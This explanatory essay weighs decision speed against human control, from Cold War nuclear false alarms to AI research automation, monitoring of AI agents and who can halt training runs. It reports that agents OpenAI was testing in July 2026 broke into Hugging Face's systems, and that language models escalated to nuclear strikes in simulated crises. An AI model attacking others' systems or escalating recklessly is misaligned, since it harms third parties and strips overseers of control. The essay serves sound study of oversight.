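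A missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner. In October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning to report such a missile off Oregon. A radar had in fact picked up part of an old rocket falling from orbit. Odom later said he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

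The main reason to decide quickly is to save the land-based missiles. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing only after Russian warheads have begun to land. A president who waits could therefore lose the silos and still retaliate, as long as someone with authority survives and can contact the submarines.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Test software simulating an attack had got into the live display. Officers at two other command centres noticed inconsistencies within a minute, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, reproduced in Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. They also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working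 normally and showed no attack. The officers concluded that the alarm was false in less than six minutes.

By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, without the president aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD staff had earlier recommended a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

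The next serious alarm came from a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command centres to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed what followed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

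At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Two minutes later, the command's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported within another minute that its sensors had detected nothing, but false numbers kept appearing on various screens. At 2:49, a Pentagon officer called a higher-level emergency conference, which prompted a command plane in the Pacific to take off. The alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than a Russian missile would have taken to arrive.

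Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the false alarm and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that every command post had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. They concluded that people had corrected the machine's mistake and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war.

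Podvig is less reassured, because he sees no good reason for the higher-level conference if everyone knew the data were wrong. On 6 June, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, yet bomber crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command then took 13 minutes to stand down after the others had agreed there was no attack. The officers judged the situation quickly and correctly, but their procedures delayed them in acting on that judgement. Podvig thinks they followed their checklists, none of which had an option for a machine they no longer trusted.

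Starting the engines was easy to reverse, and Hart and Goldwater called it prudent because bombers have only minutes to escape. But Soviet officers might have noticed the American alert and raised their own. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a Pentagon official would not rule it out. NORAD later changed the format of its test messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that they should normally check the sensors' own data before alerting the bombers.

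Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, and the hour of that day's alarm fits the story better.

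### What Stanislav Petrov did

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker where Soviet officers monitored their warning satellites. The satellites reported one American missile, then four more, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false and told his superiors so.

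Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reports that Petrov later described "a funny feeling in my gut". According to Physics Today, he also reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system. Ground radars also showed nothing, but they would not have detected missiles until some minutes later.

Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He judged correctly under great pressure, but he could not launch anything himself, and the computer had already alerted the general staff. Blair thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if officers had told them of an attack and given them a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig replies that at least three levels of command stood above Petrov's, and that somebody would have recognised the error. He also argues that the Soviet Union planned to wait for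 nuclear explosions on its territory before launching. On this view, a mistake by Petrov would at most have led leaders to prepare their forces. Nobody can test either claim, because both depend on how leaders would have behaved when frightened.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It was about the size of an American submarine missile. Russian officers worried about a single missile of that kind because it could explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack. The scientists had asked Norway's foreign ministry on 21 December 1994 to notify neighbouring countries, but the warning never reached the radar operators. The Nuclear Museum attributes this to a probable bureaucratic error.

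Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares such claims with Russian accounts that officers saw within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day, and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene afterwards. The Kremlin had a motive to remind the West of its nuclear forces while its army was struggling in Chechnya. There is good evidence of a false alarm, but only weak evidence that Yeltsin came close to launching.

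### How much an alarm proves

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an enemy has launched an attack on a given night. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of nights without one. A million such nights would include 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 nights. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack after an alarm is

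(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. People who forget how rare attacks are may assume that an alarm from a 99% accurate system is 99% likely to be right.

These figures are invented, but real warning systems also produce many more false alarms than warnings of actual attacks. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack.

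The result changes if a second, independent sensor is equally accurate, or if an attack was already more likely before the alarm:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | One sensor raises an alarm | Two sensors raise an alarm | One raises an alarm and the other does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 1% |

The second row might represent an international crisis, when an alarm that officers could safely doubt in a calm week is as likely to be true as false. The political scientist Scott Sagan criticised officials' optimism partly for this reason. False warnings occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

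The two sensors must also be independent. In June 1980, screens in Nebraska and at the Pentagon both showed missiles, but their agreement was almost no evidence of an attack because both were displaying messages from the same faulty equipment.

A sceptical officer improves on the alarm only if he has evidence that the sensor lacks. If he dismisses half of all alarms at random, he also ignores half of all real attacks, and each alarm he passes on still has a 1% chance of being real. The American officers had the raw sensor data. Petrov had to decide before radar could help him, so he relied on what he knew about American strategy and his own satellites. In March 1980, the extra evidence came from waiting. American sensors correctly detected Soviet missiles, but the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call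 on Missile Warning* that the emergency conference ended five minutes later, when it was clear that the missiles would land inside the Soviet Union.

Engineers could program some of these checks. For example, a computer could treat any report of fewer than 50 missiles as doubtful until radar confirmed it. People are most useful when the engineers did not foresee the important evidence. But people's rules of thumb can fail too, since a single missile meant to blind the radars would not look like the massive attack Petrov expected.

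### The case against relying on people

People also caused or worsened several of these incidents. Somebody failed to pass on Norway's notice, and officers sent bomber crews to their aircraft during a fault they were trying to reproduce. According to Blair, Strategic Command, which now controls American nuclear forces, mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one during an exercise.

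Managers were also slow to fix the equipment, even though officers had only minutes to correct a false alarm. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the GAO blamed poor management and inadequate computers. Hart and Goldwater found that a typical upgrade took five to seven years, partly because the military had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers.

The record of successful human judgement also cannot show that the risk of war was small. If a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so any historian will probably find that people caught every serious error. Suppose each of the four best-known alarms had a 10% chance of leading to war. The chance of avoiding war all four times would still be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

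Some strategists want to automate retaliation. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving presidents too little time, and that the United States might need an AI system to carry out responses chosen in advance. An enemy might attack first if it believed that killing a country's leaders would prevent retaliation, and automation would remove that reason to attack.

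Automating the launch decision would make nuclear war less likely only if it prevented more deliberate attacks than it caused mistaken launches. A machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake each year would have about a 5% chance of doing so within 50 years. Nobody has good estimates of either risk, but false alarms are well documented, while the attacks that automation might prevent are hypothetical.

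### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them and cut their communications before they could retaliate. The National Security Archive, drawing on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes how Perimeter could act under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch special rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

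Perimeter's officers kept a human involved in the launch decision, although Blair was uneasy that so few people held that power amid so much automation. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders cannot check how it works today.

Perimeter may have been less vulnerable to some false alarms than a president deciding whether to launch under attack. A faulty chip can show false missiles on a screen, but Perimeter looked for signs of nuclear explosions, which are much harder to fake. A leader who trusted the system could also risk waiting for better evidence. However, Perimeter lost much of its value as a deterrent because the Soviet government kept it secret from potential enemies.

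### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control or agree on how to verify it. The next month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

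Promises that humans will make the final decision do not cover the information behind it. In June 1980, people made every decision, but a chip supplied the false numbers. Podvig suggests imagining a sophisticated AI assessment in place of those numbers. Officers could see that random twos made no sense, but they might find a detailed, plausible account of an attack much harder to reject, especially given automation bias. A call to NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion.

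Researchers have also tested how language models behave in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but far more aggressive under a deadline.

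The games are a reason for caution about giving such models authority over weapons, but they do not show how often the models would launch in reality. No real lives were at stake, and nuclear strikes were ordinary moves in the rules. Neither study tested whether a model could recognise a false alarm, which was the problem the officers faced in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

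## AI research that speeds itself up, and the people who direct it

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. If this speeds up research, governments will face more new technologies each year and have less time to understand each one, so decisions about AI could become hurried. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, develops this argument. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves very quickly because AI does much of the research.

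### From faster AI to a century in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 18 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work, grows at least 25-fold a year, a rate at which it would double about every 11 weeks.

The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two yearly trends. Each year, companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. In late 2022, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text). By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04. The estimate covers only the extra copies a company could run, not any benefit from smarter models.

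MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort. That figure compares growth rates, 2,400% a year against 4%, not amounts of research. While AI does only a little research, its growth hardly affects the total. But if AI did 1% as much research as people and grew fivefold a year, it would catch up in just under three years and soon account for most of the growth in total research. They thought AI would probably match human research effort within two decades, and possibly much sooner.

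They then consider the ten years after that point:

| Yearly growth | Cautious scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort after ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

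Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first and people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives a 10,000-fold increase.

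Even the cautious scenario exceeds this by a factor of a thousand, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. By their figures, this would still be true if AI research effort grew only about 2.5-fold a year. The exact growth rates therefore matter less than whether AI can replace human researchers.

The aggressive scenario also needs a software feedback loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. This loop can fade out. If the first generation of AI researchers improves performance by 100%, the next by 50%, the next by 25% and so on, performance never reaches five times its starting level. For the loop to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance, and this must hold through many doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this roughly even odds.

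### Asymmetric acceleration

To show what such a decade would feel like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a choice made in only 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

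If everything sped up equally, including thought, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people do not. Reading, learning and persuading others take as long as before, and elections are held on the same schedule. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

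EU laws that pass at first reading take about 18 months on average. If technology moved ten times faster, it would change as much in those 18 months as it now does in 15 years.

The Cuban comparison is partly misleading, because faster research would not make ships sail faster and a naval crisis could still last for days. But leaders would have less experience to draw on when one began. In 1962, American and Soviet leaders had lived with nuclear weapons for 17 years. At ten times the pace, they would have had about 20 months to work out what such weapons meant for diplomacy and war.

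### Which decisions cannot wait for better AI

Faster research should also produce better AI advisers, so people could concentrate on making AI safe and leave other problems until AI can help with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, for example, a large manual search today will add little. But they argue that other decisions cannot wait.

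Some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government. More capable AI could not easily restore the balance of power later, because the same group would control it.

Other decisions take years to prepare. Governments need time to negotiate treaties and build institutions, and people need time to learn enough to judge what an AI adviser tells them. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so whoever holds office when the acceleration begins may still be there when it ends. Officials may also be unable to use the best AI for sensitive work unless governments change their purchasing and secrecy rules beforehand.

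Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share, so the agreement must still bind the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such a promise credible.

The argument about preparation has the best support because it relies on repeatedly measured delays. It holds even if technology speeds up only twofold or threefold. The arguments about seizing power and sharing the gains depend much more on what AI will be able to do.

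### Experiments, chips and adoption

A clinical trial cannot finish before patients have had time to respond to the treatment, however many AI researchers analyse the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that robots could eventually run many experiments at once. They also point out that average progress could be very fast even if medicine did not advance, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough.

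This last reply weakens the link to critical decisions. A century of progress in pure mathematics would give a cabinet much less to decide than a century of progress in weapons. The number of urgent decisions therefore depends on which fields speed up, which an average across fields does not show.

Computer scientists describe the effect of slow steps with Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

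1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the whole project goes about nine times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the project would go only ten times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as its AI model, Claude, writes it.

Chips and electricity are another limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected that companies could make their largest training runs another 10,000 times bigger before running short of power, probably within ten years. In a training run, computers adjust a model to improve its performance, often over weeks or months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as a constraint that may matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks.

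The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks shortages of energy or chips are unlikely to slow progress, because its trends show no sign of flattening. That is weak evidence, since growth that will eventually level off looks almost exponential at first.

New technology also takes time to spread. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White cite work by Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists showing that a general-purpose technology brings broad benefits only after heavy investment in new skills and ways of working. Electrification and industrialisation took decades of such investment. Slow adoption may give governments more time to deal with changes in employment, but it gives them none to deal with a model that can break into other companies' computers from inside the laboratory.

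### What people still do in AI research

Recursive self-improvement means AI designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached this point, though it delegates a growing share of its work to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of that share, using a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person in the loop.

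According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did not reach AL5 in any area measured.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages in July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude examined how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. Separate Claude models then rated the level of automation.

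Anthropic therefore relied on its own models to grade each other. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged this risk and the lack of a standard method. The sample may also miss work that leaves few written records, such as a conversation about which project to drop. The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because a task that moves from just below AL4 to just above it adds its full weight to the total.

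The figure does not measure speed either. If every task used to take the same time, and Claude now finished its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster.

OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

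OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of the text its agents produce. This suggests that people make the main choices but does not prove it, because an agent can propose an important change of direction in one sentence. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports a similar division of work at Anthropic, where "research taste", the judgement of which problems are worth solving, still rests mainly with people.

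OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would reduce the human role further. Fortune (2026) describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

People have already left most of the smaller decisions to machines. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people see about 50 of them. By the definitions used for bank transfers, people are out of the loop for almost all of these actions, although they still choose the projects and write the rules.

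### Has AI research sped up?

For most of 2026, published estimates put the acceleration of AI progress at less than twofold. In May, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, but admitted that it could not publish the details needed to support this. In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its report on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

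METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a higher estimate on 5 November after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

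This estimate is based partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of 37 tests into a single score. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore be late to notice an acceleration.

The evidence is hard to check. METR says in its summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help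 other companies go faster.

McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. More computing power and better human ideas can also raise test scores, so it takes judgement to separate their effects from AI's.

METR's finding is good evidence that the first part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument has begun to come true at one company. It is a long way from their conclusion about a tenfold acceleration of technology in general. A twofold speed-up at one company could grow quickly if AI starts making the choices people now make, or level off if those choices remain the slowest step.

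Better measurements would help settle this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that tests of AI's abilities may not reflect how much research it automates. They propose measuring the effects of automation directly, including whether safety research and human oversight keep up.

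### Nine days in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. The timeline shows how quickly people understood what had happened and responded.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
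| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and shuts down a service it uses for training | 9 |

OpenAI acted the same day it understood the problem. Almost all of the delay was the time it took to notice the attack and work out who was behind it. Engineers had seen unusual traffic from OpenAI's agents as early as May, so OpenAI had some sign of trouble for longer than the nine days.

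Whether nine days is slow depends on what the company is responding to. If AI models' capability doubled every four months, it would grow by only about 5% in nine days. But at the rate Anthropic reported for August, its agents would make about 300 million decisions in that time. A company can therefore respond fast enough to keep up with its research progress and still be far too slow to stop an agent from doing harm.

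### Who can stop a training run

The power to stop a run lies mostly inside the laboratory. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up or pause its systems, and in July it showed that they could shut down a service many runs depended on. Its account does not name who made that decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that for the power to stop a run to be more than "a claim", a laboratory should name the person who holds it and show that someone has used or tested it.

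Another recommendation is to protect junior staff who object. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and managers may not punish them for it. A "no-go" from any station is enough to delay a rocket launch. A researcher who spots a problem in a training run will act sooner if she has similar authority than if she must first persuade an executive whose bonus depends on the release.

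Outsiders have much less power. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, in most laboratories they can ask questions, give warnings or publish what they know, but cannot stop anything. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. That access should help them notice problems sooner, but would not by itself let them stop a run.

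In two disagreements with Anthropic, METR could only publish its view. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought its report showed that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish replied that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR had earlier judged, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

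Governments can force a company to act, but the clearest example concerns models that customers were already using. Weyl and colleagues report that after the US export controls of June 2026, Anthropic disabled the two models covered within hours. The controls did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

| Who | What they have been able to do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated monitor | Block one action by an agent | Usually within seconds |
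| OpenAI's staff | Shut down a service used for training | The day they understood the attack, nine days after it began |
| US government | Make a company withdraw released models | Within hours of the order |
| METR | Inspect, warn and publish | After an 11-week review |

Stopping work on one model may also have little effect on the total amount of research. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using more computing power for other models.

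People can usually stop a training run safely, unlike an aircraft or a power grid. Engineers save copies of the model during training, so after a false alarm they can resume from a recent one. They mainly lose time, though that can matter a great deal to a company with close rivals. But if a run includes agents that have already broken into another company's computers, stopping it cannot undo what they have done.

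## The arguments for and against taking people out

When a person has to approve a machine's decision, the approval takes time but may prevent a mistake. A simple test compares these two effects. Let D be the cost of the delay, L the loss from an error, h the chance of an error with the person, and m the chance without them. Removing the person is cheaper if

D > (m − h)L

Suppose the delay costs 5, and errors occur in 1% of decisions with a person and 2% without.

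| Loss from an error | Saving from a faster decision | Added expected loss from errors | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | Remove the person |
| 500 | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| 10,000 | 5 | 100 | Keep the person |

Delay costs more when a problem grows quickly. If the cost of delay doubles every four months, it will rise from 5 to 40 in a year, and removing the person will then be cheaper unless an error costs more than 4,000. But errors may become more expensive too. If both costs grow at the same rate, the growth doesn't change whether removing the person is cheaper.

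Error rates are hard to measure when errors are rare. If an error costs 10,000, a person is worth keeping if they prevent just one error in every 2,000 decisions. Yet a machine that makes no mistakes in 2,000 trials could still have an error rate as high as 1 in 670, and decisions like lockdowns can't be tested thousands of times. The person's contribution is also uncertain, since experiments on supervision have found that reviewers miss many of a machine's errors, and a reviewer who catches none only adds delay.

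The test also treats each decision separately, so it leaves out the danger of thousands of machines making the same mistake at once, and the skills people lose when they stop practising. It measures every outcome on one scale, although people disagree about how to weigh a death against a delay. It leaves out who made a decision and whether people can challenge it, which may matter to them even if the result is good.

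### Formulas against expert judgement

The best evidence for removing people comes from research on prediction. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as students' grades or whether a prisoner would violate parole. An expert can study the case and form an opinion, or a clerk can enter a few facts, such as the prisoner's age and number of convictions, into a formula. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, the formulas consistently did better in the twenty studies Meehl reviewed, though many clinical psychologists refused to believe it.

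Later reviews mostly supported him. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl had already concluded from 136 studies that formulas almost always do at least as well as people (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

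Kuncel and colleagues (2013) report that people collect information well but combine it less well than an equation does. For example, an interviewer may notice that a job applicant answers technical questions unusually clearly, but then give this too much weight compared with test scores. An employer could therefore keep the interviewer to rate the answers and let a formula combine the ratings.

Meehl himself described the best-known objection to relying on formulas alone. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor has a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Officers who dismissed false missile warnings similarly used evidence that their alarm systems did not take into account. But experts find too many such exceptions. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that when experts are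 free to overrule a formula, they introduce errors more often than they correct them. Overruling it only for rare and obvious exceptions might work better.

The evidence for formulas is weaker in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* notes that earlier reviews mixed medicine with finance and education, and that simple rules of thumb sometimes beat statistical models. It found that diagnostic formulas were rarely better than doctors. Often one method missed fewer illnesses but raised more false alarms, so the better choice depended on which mistake was worse.

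A formula also needs many past cases with known outcomes. Parole boards have thousands of these, but a government facing a new disease has almost none. The research therefore supports removing people from frequent, similar decisions much more strongly than from rare critical ones. Most of these studies tested simple equations, so a company that wants a modern AI system to make decisions still has to test that system.

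### Inconsistent people and consistent machines

Different people judge the same case differently, and the same person sometimes judges it differently from one day to the next. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to set premiums for the same cases. A customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter set it. Two underwriters' figures typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as the executives had expected.

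Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006), who compared psychologists' predictions with statistical ones, note that a statistical method can be completely reproducible. Experts are less consistent, so an equation fitted to an expert's own past judgements can sometimes predict better than the expert, because it applies the expert's usual reasoning the same way every time.

The results vary, however. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a review of such equations, includes a study in which an equation outperformed nine physicians at judging the risk of heart disease. Another did slightly worse than 40 family doctors at deciding when to prescribe an antidepressant. Such an equation can also remove something useful, such as an expert's sense that two symptoms matter only when they occur together.

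Consistency is valuable only if the program is usually right. If one underwriter charges too little and another too much, their errors partly cancel across the company, but a program that always charges too little could bankrupt it. On the other hand, an auditor can find a program's bias by rerunning the same cases, whereas an underwriter may not remember why she chose a figure.

### Rivals who automate

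A company may remove people because its competitors do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investments and supplies, which would put companies that insist on close human oversight at a serious disadvantage. They see the same pressure on countries that rely on people for defence. They also cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is quicker. A company with human reviewers could then lose partners even if its decisions were better.

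The pressure can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two insurers decide whether to keep the staff who check their software, and one of them has these profits:

| | Rival keeps its staff | Rival removes its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own staff | £10 million | £5 million |
| Removes its own staff | £14 million | £8 million |

This insurer earns more by removing its staff, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both remove their staff and each earns £8 million, when each would have earned £10 million if both had kept them. Neither gains customers from the other, and both pay for more mistakes.

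Competition therefore explains why people might lose their roles, but it does not show that removing them is wise. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly argues that public institutions will treat human deliberation as a bottleneck and remove it. The argument is theoretical, and an institution that recognizes this danger can support a rule that binds everyone. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules would last, because the more profit a rule makes companies give up, the more they gain by evading it. Between countries, such rules may be unenforceable.

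Acting faster also does not always give a company an advantage, as Knight Capital's runaway trading system showed. Competition discourages careless automation when a company bears the harm from its own mistakes, but may reward it when the public does, as when a laboratory releases a virus.

### The benefits that slow decisions postpone

Keeping people at every step limits how fast a whole project can go, however fast the machines become. This matters because growth can save lives. If a new drug would save 12,000 lives a year, six months of extra review would lead to about 6,000 deaths. These deaths are as irreversible as deaths from a dangerous drug, but harder to notice because nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved.

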